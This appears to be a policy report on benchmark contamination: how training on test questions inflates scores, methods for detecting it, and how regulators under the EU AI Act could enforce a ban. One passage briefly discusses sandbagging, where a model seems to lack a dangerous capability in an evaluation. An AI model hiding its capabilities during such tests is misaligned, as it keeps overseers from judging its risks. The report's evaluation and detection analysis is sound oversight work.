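Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is computation, *c* is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The important number is *θ*, the average lead of the newer models over older ones that used the same computation.

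After every model was trained on the same practice questions, *θ* fell from 7.3 points to 0.5 on MMLU and from 19.1 points to 0.5 on GSM8K, even though the practice questions for MMLU came from other multiple-choice benchmarks. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and some that had been guessing gained more than ten points. This suggests that the newer models had already received most of the benefit of such training.

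The practice removed the differences between generations of models but not those between small and large training runs. Computation still explained 99% of the variation in adjusted MMLU scores.

In the experiment that used only older models, models given practice scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without it. These leads were slightly larger than those of the real newer models. Further practice for both groups reduced the lead to less than a point, so this adjustment can remove an advantage that the researchers created.

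It changes several comparisons that people make from benchmark tables:

| Comparison | Before equal practice | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Three model families: Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 | Qwen 1.5 leads, and Pythia does no better than guessing | All three follow similar trends |
| Progress since November 2023 for a given amount of computation | Large | About one-sixth as large |
| Computation at which models start to beat guessing on MMLU | About 10²² operations | Less than a twentieth of that |

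The last row matters for tests of dangerous capabilities. A model may seem to lack an ability only because it hasn't practiced the test's format, and a small amount of practice may reveal the ability. A regulator worried about sandbagging could require the same practice for every model before such a test.

The adjustment requires training each model, which outsiders cannot do with most commercial systems unless the developer helps. The regulator also needs suitable practice questions, which are scarce in specialised fields. The effects may also be larger or smaller in current models than in those tested.

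### How much a ban on test questions would remove

The newer models' lead on MMLU might have come from memorised test questions, which a ban would prevent, or from practice, which it would allow. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the two by changing the format. MMLU normally has the model choose from four listed options. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation.

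On MMLU, the newer models led by 6.8 points in the multiple-choice format but only 0.8 in the cloze format. They had no significant lead on ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that normally use cloze. When the researchers rewrote those benchmarks as multiple-choice questions, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised MMLU answers could not have produced that lead, so the newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions. Their lead would probably have been nearly the same if every developer had obeyed a ban on training on test questions.

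Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of each benchmark. Its gain on the other half gives a second, rough estimate of what a developer could achieve by writing new questions of the same kind and training on them.

| Benchmark | Gain on questions in training | Gain on the other half | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 21.9 points | 21.3 points | 97% |
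| ZebraLogic | 11.5 points | 6.5 points | 57% |
| MBPP | 16.6 points | 2.4 points | 14% |

The shares are imprecise, since most of the scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points. The ZebraLogic figure is probably too high, because about half of that benchmark was already in Olmo 3's training data. Still, a ban would evidently matter much more for a benchmark like MBPP, where each exercise is different and knowing one answer rarely helps with the next, than for one like MuSR, whose questions follow a common structure. A developer could buy questions similar to MuSR's and get almost the whole gain legally.

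So a ban on training on test items would probably leave most of the average distortion between developers in place, but it would prevent the largest individual distortions. Training on 144 copies of the test questions raised a 124-million-parameter model's score to 96%, which no amount of practice without those questions achieved. A regulator with a pass mark has good reason to care about such extreme cases, even if they are rare.

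Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can effectively prohibit training on the test task. They compare it to high-altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which left runners better prepared. The organisers didn't forbid such training, and other athletes took it up. The comparison is persuasive for practice on the task, but it does not extend to memorising the test questions.

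### From small models to frontier models

None of these experiments trained a frontier model. The largest model given test questions during pretraining had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, whereas Llama 3 already used 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Larger models have more capacity to memorize test questions, but their larger training sets also dilute those questions more.

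In Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model, the 100 copies of MATH that pushed scores near the maximum made up about 2% of the training data. Reaching the same share of 15 trillion tokens would take more than 200,000 copies. A larger model needs a smaller share, but nobody has measured how much smaller at this scale. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the training settings of Llama 3 405B that the model had forgotten the data from the beginning of its training. They calculated how quickly old adjustments fade, but did not test the model's memory of particular questions.

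The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. More copies raised scores in nearly every setting, and training on more clean data afterwards reduced the advantage. The thresholds, such as 100 copies for a written solution, will almost certainly differ for frontier models. As the GSM1k results suggested, stronger models also have less to gain from memorised answers.

Stray copies of test questions in a web crawl are therefore likely to do less harm to a frontier model than the small experiments suggest, particularly if they appear early in training. Copies in post-training are more worrying, because little or no clean data follows them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH's official practice problems partly overwrote what heavily contaminated models had memorised, but this would not happen if a developer added the test questions last. None of these experiments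 used test questions in reinforcement learning, the stage in which Olmo 3's training data contained copies of ZebraLogic.

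## Detecting a breach from a model's outputs

In the training experiments, the researchers knew which models had trained on the test questions. An outsider has to infer this from a finished model's behavior, and may miss a contaminated model or accuse a clean one. The share of clean models that a detection test wrongly flags is its false-positive rate. A regulator who wants to fine a company has to be able to show that this rate is low, but most methods don't make that possible.

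### Methods by the access they need

An investigator who has the training data can search it for the test questions, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 with runs of 13 matching words. Few outsiders can do this without the developer's help. The search also produces false alarms, because unrelated documents share a lot of wording. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compared held-out documents from the Pile, a public collection of training text, with the rest of the collection. On average, 41% of the seven-word runs in the held-out medical papers also occurred in the training documents, as did 77% of those in the held-out computer code.

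An investigator who lacks access to the training data can ask the model to recite a benchmark's canary string. No model could guess a long random string, so a correct recital shows that the string was in the training data. The benchmark's questions may not have been, since other web pages can quote the string without them.

Other methods use the probability that the model assigns to each token of a text. They are forms of membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that membership inference could work on classification models trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

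A common method for language models is Min-K%, which Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023. Any model finds most words in a sentence fairly easy to predict, so those words reveal little. Min-K% therefore takes only the *k*% of tokens that the model found least likely, and averages how surprising they were:

score = −(1/|*M*|) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in *M*.

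Here *M* is the set of least likely tokens, |*M*| is how many there are, and *p* is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A low score suggests that the model has trained on the text. Suppose the tarvolin question has 40 tokens and *k* is 10, so *M* contains four tokens. A clean model might give them probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2%, 1% and 2%, for a score of 5.4. For a model that has trained on the question, the four least likely tokens might have probabilities of 10%, 20%, 20% and 40%, for a score of 1.6.

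In practice the difference is usually tiny. Duan and colleagues tested Min-K% and four other methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters and public training data. They gave each method one text from the training data and one unseen text, and measured how often it picked out the training text. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. With the largest model, Min-K% reached 51.7% on Wikipedia articles and 51.2% on medical papers. No method passed 60% on anything except computer code. Two likely reasons are that models train on most texts only about once, among billions of others, and that unseen texts share much of their wording with the training data.

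Rewording makes detection even harder. The team replaced 5% of the tokens in some training texts with tokens of similar meaning, then applied two of the methods with thresholds that would flag up to 10% of unseen texts. The methods flagged 2% to 8% of the altered texts, so they would be less likely to flag a lightly reworded test question than a question the model had never trained on.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that these methods still work on language models if the investigator pools many documents. A benchmark suits this approach because it has hundreds or thousands of questions. If scores are normally distributed, a 52% success rate at telling seen from unseen texts corresponds to a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations between the two groups. That difference is too small to judge one question by, but for the average of 5,000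 questions it amounts to five standard errors. Averaging also magnifies every other difference. If the test questions are 0.07 standard deviations easier to predict than the comparison texts, a model that never trained on them will produce the same result as one that did.

An outsider who can see only a model's replies can give the model the start of a test question and check whether it supplies the rest, as Wu and colleagues did with Qwen. This method relies on strong memorisation, so it can miss a model that has memorised just enough to pick the right answers in a multiple-choice test.

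### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test with a calculable false-positive rate. The test uses the order in which questions appear in a benchmark's published file. If that order is random, a model that has never trained on the file should assign it no higher probability than any other order, but training on the file may raise that probability because the model can learn which question follows which.

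The investigator joins all the questions into one long text in the published order and obtains the probability that the model assigns to it. The next step is to shuffle the questions and do the same again, *m* times in all. If *b* of the shuffled versions are at least as probable as the published one, the result is

*p* = (1 + *b*)/(*m* + 1).

For a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark, the published order is equally likely to take any place when it and its *m* shuffles are ranked by probability. A *p*-value of 0.01 or less therefore occurs at most 1% of the time. With 99 shuffles, *p* is 0.03 if two of them are at least as probable as the published order, and 0.01, the lowest possible value, if none are. Reaching 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 shuffles, and the model would have to process the whole benchmark for each one.

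The team therefore prefers a second version, which divides the file into perhaps 50 blocks of neighbouring questions. Within each block, the investigator subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. For a clean model, these differences should average zero. If their mean across 50 blocks is half a standard deviation above zero, that is about 3.5 standard errors, which a clean model would produce roughly once in 2,000 tries. This version can detect a slight but consistent preference for the published order, and *p* has no fixed minimum, but the false-positive rate is approximate instead of exact.

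Oren and colleagues checked the method by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and adding ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions each to the training data.

| Copies in the training data | Test sets | Detected | Values of *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 in 100 billion, or less |
| 50 | 3 | 3 | Too small for the software to represent |
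| 100 | 1 | 1 | Too small for the software to represent |

In a further experiment with one to seven copies, the test detected some sets at two copies and became reliable at around four. Missing a single copy may not matter much, but four copies were enough to raise multiple-choice scores in Bordt and colleagues' experiments, so the threshold leaves little safety margin.

The team then tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Pythia and GPT-2 on eight public benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a science test called ARC. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 38, to allow for the 38 results in the same table, gives 0.0013. The result is therefore borderline, and the team warns readers against relying on it.

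The test falsely flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files for at least one of two models that could not have trained on them: GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and a model trained only on medical literature. The questions in those files were probably never in random order. A file might group similar questions together, for example, and any model would assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Without these two models for comparison, the investigators could have wrongly accused a developer of training on the test data because of how the questions were ordered.

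Later studies applied the test to benchmarks in other languages. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports contamination in every model it tested except the base version of Gemma, in datasets such as the reading test XQuAD. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) compares models before and after instruction training to find out when the contamination happened. These findings hold only if the benchmark's published order was random. A reading test that groups questions by passage would violate this assumption, and a very small *p* would not reveal the mistake.

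The test also detects only training on copies of the file in its original order. If a developer shuffles the questions before training, as part of ordinary data preparation or to hide the evidence, the model will have no preference for the published order. The test would also miss training on paraphrases of the questions or on their source documents. Oren and colleagues designed it for benchmarks that a filter accidentally lets into the training data, and acknowledge that nobody could expect to detect determined concealment.

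### Why the false-positive rate is usually unknown

The ordering test gets its comparison from shuffling, so it needs no information about how clean models behave on the benchmark. A low Min-K% score, however, means nothing unless one knows what a clean model would have scored on the same text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024; not the Zhang of the GSM1k study) argues that nobody can find this out for commercial models. The proper method would be to retrain the model many times without the test questions and count how often the detection test still flagged the retrained models. Outsiders have neither the data nor the training procedure, and retraining a large model even once is extremely expensive.

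Investigators therefore look for substitutes, and usually run the detection test on texts too recent for the model to have seen. Duan and colleagues showed that this can be misleading. When their unseen Wikipedia articles dated from August 2023 onwards and the articles from the training data were from before March 2020, the success rate of Min-K% rose from 51.7% to 71.9%. The increase came from the newer articles' unfamiliar names and topics, not from any improvement in recognising training data. *SoK* (2024), a review named for "systematisation of knowledge", examined six datasets from earlier research with this kind of design. In all six, a program that only counted words, without using any language model, found strong differences between the supposedly seen and unseen texts.

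Even a perfectly matched set of unseen texts would not rule out a false accusation. Suppose that, through chance in training, one question is very easy for half of all clean models, while the other questions are hard for every clean model. A test that flags easy questions would wrongly flag half of the clean models on that one question, yet trying the test on the other questions would suggest that it never makes a mistake. The investigator has only one trained model to examine and cannot tell whether it is a clean model for which that question happens to be easy.

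Some researchers reduce the difference in dates by comparing texts from just before a model's cutoff with texts from just after it. But this works only for material published within a few weeks of the cutoff, and most benchmarks are older. The developer may also have last collected that kind of material a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the texts being compared were in the training data.

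Another idea is to compare a published text with versions that its author could have published instead. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web is full of reviews and fan fiction that use the name.

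A model could learn from benchmark questions even if its developer carefully excluded the benchmark itself from the training data. Suppose the organisers publish a random half of their questions and keep the rest private for comparison. Forum posts that discuss the published half may then enter the training data. If the model does better on that half, a regulator has good reason to distrust the score but could not prove that the developer trained on the benchmark file.

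The objection is therefore stronger against using these methods to prove a breach than against using them to decide which results to double-check.

Zhang and colleagues accept long verbatim passages as proof that a model trained on them, under mild assumptions. The false-positive rate is roughly the number of prompts the investigator tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" therefore proves nothing, because there are few plausible alternatives. But if each of the next 50 tokens in a passage could plausibly have been either of two words, there are about 10¹⁵ continuations, and the chance of a coincidental match after a million prompts is about one in a billion. This calculation assumes that all the continuations are equally likely, which is never quite true. Even a solid match shows only that the model trained on the passage, not where the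 developer got it. If the benchmark took its problems from a public contest, the developer may have collected them from the contest's website.

### Tests planned before release

Benchmark organisers don't need a clean model for comparison if they make a random choice before publishing and record the alternatives. Suppose they draw one marker at random from a million meaningless strings and put it in the test files. Later they rank all million strings by the probability the model assigns them. Even a clean model will rank some strings higher than others, but each was equally likely to be drawn. If the model never trained on the marker, there is therefore only a 1% chance that the marker ranks in the top 10,000.

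With *N* possible markers, the false-positive rate for a place in the top *k* is at most *k*/*N*. Zhang and colleagues prove this when the marker is drawn at random and publishing it does not affect anything else in the training data. A meaningless string hidden in a file fits the second condition well, since nobody is likely to write about it. The same argument supports the ordering test if the organisers shuffled the questions before release. Oren and colleagues urge organisers to do this and to announce it.

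A developer can easily delete a marker and keep the questions, so other designs put the random choice into the questions themselves. In 2025 Tom Sander and colleagues proposed watermarking them. Before release, a language model rewords each question while slightly favouring "green" words, which a secret random key selects from the vocabulary. A model that trains on the questions picks up a slight preference for the same words. The organisers, who know the key, can count green words in the model's predictions, excluding any it could have copied from the prompt. A model that has not trained on the questions has no information about the key, so its count should differ from the expected number only by chance.

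A watermark can provide very strong statistical evidence. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a passage with 28 green tokens, when a person's writing would contain about 9. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion. They also cite earlier work by Sander's group that could detect training on watermarked text even when that text was only 5% of the training data. A benchmark would normally be a far smaller share, so this result does not show how well watermarked questions would work.

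Takashi Ishida and colleagues proposed a different method in 2025, in which the organisers write questions with several correct answers and choose one at random as the official answer. Suppose each question in the tarvolin exam asks for one of the two enzymes that a drug blocks, and the organisers toss a coin to decide which one goes in the answer key. A model with perfect medical knowledge that has not trained on the key will match it half the time on average. On 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 56% is about 3.8 standard errors above the expected 50%. A model that has not trained on the key would score that high less than once in 10,000 tries.

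This test is unusually sensitive for strong models, which score almost the same on an old test as on a fresh one. A model that knows the answers to all the other questions needs to memorise only 12% of the answer key to score 56%. Weaker models are harder to catch by their total score. A model that can answer 60% of new questions and has memorised 15% of the key will score about 40%, well below the suspicious range.

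The organisers can deal with this by counting only the questions to which the model gave one of the two correct answers. A clean model should match the key on half of those, however weak it is. The contaminated model in this example would give a correct answer to 660 questions and match the key on 405 of them, or 61%, which is nearly six standard errors above 50%.

The official answer to each question has to be chosen by an actual coin flip. If the question writers tend to pick the better-known enzyme, clean models will also match the key more than half the time. The design also limits clean models to an average score of 50%, so a regulator would have to lower the pass mark.

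Randomised answers still reveal a breach after the questions are shuffled and thoroughly reworded, changes that would defeat the ordering test and weaken a watermark. But a developer who knows about the design could avoid detection by training the model on both correct answers to every question, so that it matches the key only half the time. This would do little for an excellent model, but it could raise a very weak one to 50%, the same score as a perfect model that wasn't trained on the test.

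### False alarms across many checks

A regulator that runs many checks can wrongly flag some models even if the method's stated false-positive rate is accurate. Suppose an agency tests 20 models on 20 benchmarks with a method that has a 1% false-positive rate. If all 400 combinations are clean, the agency should expect about four false alarms. If the checks are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 98%.

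The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how common contamination is. The following table assumes the method also catches 80% of real cases.

| Contaminated combinations out of 400 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 55% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 19% |
| 100 | 80 | 3 | 4% |

The agency could lower its threshold to 0.05/400, or 0.000125, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%. The simple version of the ordering test needs at least 7,999 shuffles to produce a p-value that low. A stricter threshold would also miss more real cases.

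Repeating the ordering test with new shuffles doesn't provide independent confirmation, because a clean model that happens to assign the published order an unusually high probability will do so again. A second method that depends on a separate random choice would be more useful, such as a marker in addition to a shuffled order. False alarms can also cluster, as they did with the MMLU files. A benchmark in a non-random order may produce a false alarm for nearly every model, which the agency might mistake for industry-wide cheating.

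### A black-box audit of commercial models

Most of the statistical tests need token probabilities, which major providers increasingly restrict, according to *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method needs only the model's predicted next token. The investigator gives the model part of a document and records whether it predicts the next token correctly. The investigator then adds passages from similar documents in the same dataset before the same prompt and records whether the prediction changes.

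The extra passages usually help the model predict an unfamiliar document, because they show it what kind of text to expect. They are more likely to interfere if the model has memorised the document. The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that went from right to wrong. In one published example, extra passages corrected 2 predictions and made 11 wrong for a patent text from the training data, a score of 0.85. For a later patent text, they corrected 10 and made 1 wrong, a score of 0.09.

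Only about a tenth of predictions change. To save money, the team tests up to 16 positions in each document, at points where the wording matches a phrase in the extra passages. With 100 documents, that takes at most 3,200 requests per dataset.

Lau and colleagues first tried this on 11 models with known training data. The method detected 116 of the 129 cases in which a model had trained on a dataset, and wrongly flagged 9 of the 179 in which it had not. Min-K% detected only 16 of the 129 at a similar false-positive rate, even though it uses token probabilities.

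These figures are less general than they look. The 129 cases come from only 19 collections of text, which the team tested on several related models, and most are large collections such as Wikipedia rather than benchmarks. Six of the nine false alarms came from a single set of recent patents. The unseen datasets were also newer than the models, a design that Duan and colleagues criticised. A program could partly tell seen from unseen datasets by their wording alone.

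The team answered this criticism with further experiments. In the clearest one, they trained a 410-million-parameter model on the benchmarks GSM8K and MBPP in four combinations. The texts were the same every time, so only the training could change the scores.

| Model trained on | Score for GSM8K | Score for MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Only GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.07 |
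| Only MBPP | 0.07 | 0.64 |

The score clearly responds to training. But the model made four passes through the data at the end of its training, which is much more exposure than it would get from a stray copy in a web crawl. In a larger experiment that randomly assigned datasets to 56 versions of various models, the method ranked a seen dataset above an unseen one 86% of the time, compared with 95% in the main study. Min-K% did slightly better in the larger experiment, at 88%. Later training can weaken detection signals, though it made little difference to most of the models in this study.

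The method did not work on commercial models. Lau and colleagues tried it on Kimi K2.6, two DeepSeek models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, at a total cost of at most $133. The method needs the model to continue a document, but about 93% of the Claude models' replies to prompts without extra passages were written like a chatbot answering a user. Opus scored the maximum of 1.00 on MATH-500, but this came from three changed predictions in a single document. For Kimi and the DeepSeek models, datasets that had probably been in the training data scored about the same as datasets from 2026.

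Strong models predict ordinary text so well that extra passages rarely make a difference. MMLU scored no higher than the recent datasets on any of the five models, which could mean that the models had not memorised it or that the method could no longer detect memorisation. Some providers have also stopped letting users supply the beginning of a model's reply, which the method relies on. Lau and colleagues conclude that such evidence alone cannot prove that a developer trained on particular data.

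For such models, randomised answers are probably the most practical of the sound designs, because the evaluator needs only the model's ordinary replies. But organisers must build in the randomisation before publishing the benchmark, so it cannot be added to tests that are already public, such as MMLU.

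## Enforcement by inspection, penalties and secret tests

A regulator with legal powers can demand to see how a developer trained a model, rather than guess from the model's replies. But inspectors need to know what to look for. A rule that only forbids "training on test data" does not specify which data and stages of training it covers, how much a test question must be reworded to count as a different question, or whether a developer is liable for doing so accidentally.

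### What the rule would have to define

Suppose a law forbids developers to knowingly include exact copies of test questions in pretraining data. Inspectors could check for copies with a text search and would rarely accuse anyone wrongly, but developers could easily evade the law. They could have another model reword the questions, or add exact copies in post-training instead. The word "knowingly" would also protect developers who never check their data.

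A broad law might adopt Spiesberger and colleagues' definition of a duplicate and forbid any training example that is enough to solve a test question. Ordinary programming exercises would then count as duplicates of MBPP questions. Developers could not comply, because the usual cleaning tools miss most reworded duplicates. If every developer is breaking the law, the regulator can choose whom to punish, and being careful does not make a developer any safer.

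Defining the offence by where the material came from would probably work better. The rule could cover training, at any stage, on the questions and answers of listed tests or on anything copied, translated or reworded from them. Training on an exercise about flattening a list would be legal if a teacher had written the exercise independently and illegal if somebody had adapted it from MBPP. Two identical exercises could then have different legal status, so enforcement would depend on the developer's records of its sources. The rule would also need a separate clause on using test scores to choose between versions of a model, because that involves no training on the questions.

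Liability without fault would punish accidents such as the ZebraLogic copies in Olmo 3's data, and would discourage developers from looking for such errors and publishing them. If the rule required intent, proving it would usually take internal messages. The EU's fines for providers of general-purpose models fall between these two standards, applying when a provider acted "intentionally or negligently" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Under that standard, a developer might be liable for not searching for exact copies, but probably not for missing a paraphrase that the usual tools also miss.

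### The EU's powers of inspection

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can start by requesting the documentation that developers have to keep under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*). Before making a request, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

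Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model to fill gaps left by the documents or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an online interface or other technical means, including source code.

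Article 92 concerns access to the model, so a demand to search the training data would probably have to rest on Article 91's "additional information". Access to the model would still help a lot, because an inspector with the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can calculate the token probabilities that the ordering test and Min-K% require, which many companies no longer provide. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect model weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. An implementing regulation on evaluations and fines now appears on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

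The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security and independent external evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

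In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report. The Commission had not named the companies, and a request does not imply that a company broke the law. None of these accounts mentions a question about benchmark data. The Commission could use the same article of the law to ask, for example, whether a developer searched its training data for a particular test and what it found.

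### What developers disclose

The requests for training-data summaries came after a year in which the leading companies had published none. The duty to publish took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reported finding five summaries. Four met the law's standard, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI project Apertus, but Microsoft's summary for Phi did not. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published nothing that followed the official template.

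Small teams published adequate summaries, so cost is a poor excuse for the large companies. But even a good summary would be of limited use against contamination, because it describes the data sources in general terms. It might reveal that a developer collected pages from a site that hosts benchmarks, but not whether the questions remained after filtering.

Angulo and colleagues examined what developers and evaluators disclose about individual scores. They selected 41 documents, of which 21 came from seven organisations and 20 were evaluation papers. Two people from outside the research team checked each document for eight kinds of information, including the model's test conditions and any precautions against each of the five types of contamination. They recorded whether the document gave the information in full, mentioned it without enough detail, or left it out.

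Of the 38 documents left in the analysis, 21% mentioned precautions against direct contamination at all, and only 5% gave full information on them. Across all documents and the eight kinds of information, 11% of entries were complete and 60% were absent. System cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model, gave the least information. Angulo and colleagues attribute this partly to limited space, because one card may cover dozens of evaluations.

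The two readers often disagreed about what a document disclosed. The paper measures their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across the eight kinds of information, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. Some of the low values hide how often the readers gave the same answer. On derivative contamination they did so 79% of the time, but kappa was zero because nearly every answer was "absent", so chance alone would produce about that much agreement.

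After the researchers clarified the instructions, 18 disputes remained about answers that a model finds during a test. Ten of these were about whether the question applied to the document at all. Rarity does not explain the disagreement. One reader who coded five documents a second time was fairly consistent, with a kappa of 0.84.

The study was small, with only one pair of readers, and their task was harder than that of a developer filling in a form about its own evaluation. It still matters for anyone drafting a disclosure duty, because if two trained readers cannot agree on whether a company has disclosed something, a court may not agree with the regulator either. The law would have to specify when each question applies and what counts as a full answer. Even a clear form would not prevent a developer from giving false answers.

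### Insiders and auditors

Employees are often the first to know that their company has gamed a test, as they were at Volkswagen. An engineer could also supply internal messages showing who added test questions to the training data and why, which no statistical test can reveal.

The AI Office now has an anonymous reporting tool for people who work with developers of general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that they can submit a report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The ordinary complaints tool is not anonymous and excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, which are the most relevant to benchmark evaluations. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain about those duties through a third channel. A rival developer or an academic who suspects contamination therefore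 has no obvious formal route, although either could alert the scientific panel.

California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but the law does not require an independent audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

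If a state requires audits, the Gujarat experiment suggests that it should not let developers choose and pay their own auditors. The auditor would also need reliable evidence, since a developer that trained on the test questions could leave them out of the data it hands over.

### Checking a training run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to catch a developer who hands over a false dataset. The developer has to cooperate from the start:

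1. Before training, the developer calculates a hash for every item in its data, which is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the item. It combines these hashes with a random number of its choice into a single seed. The seed determines the model's starting numbers and the order in which it trains on the data.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Most developers do this already.
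3. After training, it gives the inspector the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
4. The inspector recalculates the seed and checks that the starting numbers and the order match it. A developer who had removed test questions from the dataset after training would get a different seed, and therefore a different order.
5. The inspector samples items from each stretch of training and measures how much better the next checkpoint predicts them than it predicts unseen text. Models briefly overfit to whatever they have just trained on, so a checkpoint that the developer invented will fail this test.
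6. The inspector looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints, repeats the training for any suspicious stretch, and compares the resulting model with the developer's own checkpoint.

If the inspector samples 1% of the data, the new tests add about 1.3% to the computation used for training. Repeating parts of the training takes additional computation.

The team tried the method on a small model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. In one experiment, they secretly added computer code that made up 5% of the data in one stretch of training. Step 5 did not detect the code because the inspector samples only the data the developer declared. But the model had changed more than usual during that stretch, and repeating the training confirmed that something was missing from the declared data.

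A benchmark would be much harder to find this way. Each stretch contained about 490 million tokens, so the added code was roughly 25 million. At 100 tokens a question, all of MMLU is about 1.4 million tokens, or 0.3% of one stretch. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not detect small changes, such as a modest amount of data added to a few stretches.

An inspector enforcing a ban on training on test data knows what the undeclared data would be, so they could measure how well each checkpoint predicts the test questions and look for a sudden improvement. This seems promising for detecting repeated copies of the questions in the training data, but it would need testing, because a single copy might improve the predictions too little to notice.

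A more serious limit is that the method does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data are not known in advance and the developer cannot fix their order at the start. The ZebraLogic copies were in reinforcement learning data. The inspector also needs access to confidential data and weights, and hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work on a secure computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. They describe their tests as an opening proposal and do not claim to have proved them secure.

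The law would also have to require developers to complete the first step before training begins, because a regulator cannot use the full method on a model whose developer never fixed the seed.

### When a fine would deter

A developer that responds only to money will obey a rule if the chance of proof multiplied by the fine is greater than the gain from breaking it:

*qF* > *G*,

where *q* is the chance that the regulator proves a breach, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain. Article 101 of the AI Act limits fines on developers of general-purpose models to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. If the chance of proof is 5%, the expected fine is at most €60 million.

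| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Expected maximum with a 5% chance of proof | Chance of proof needed to deter a gain of €100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | €0.75 million | No chance is high enough |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €7.5 million | More than 67% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €60 million | More than 8.3% |

Larger companies probably have more to gain, so it may be fairer to measure the gain as a share of turnover. For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine deters a gain worth 1% of turnover only if the chance of proof is above one in three. Nothing in the evidence on detection suggests that a regulator could reach that level from a model's outputs alone. The law also bases the maximum fine on turnover from the preceding financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If a company's turnover rose from €10 billion to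 €40 billion in a year, its maximum fine would be €300 million, based on the smaller figure.

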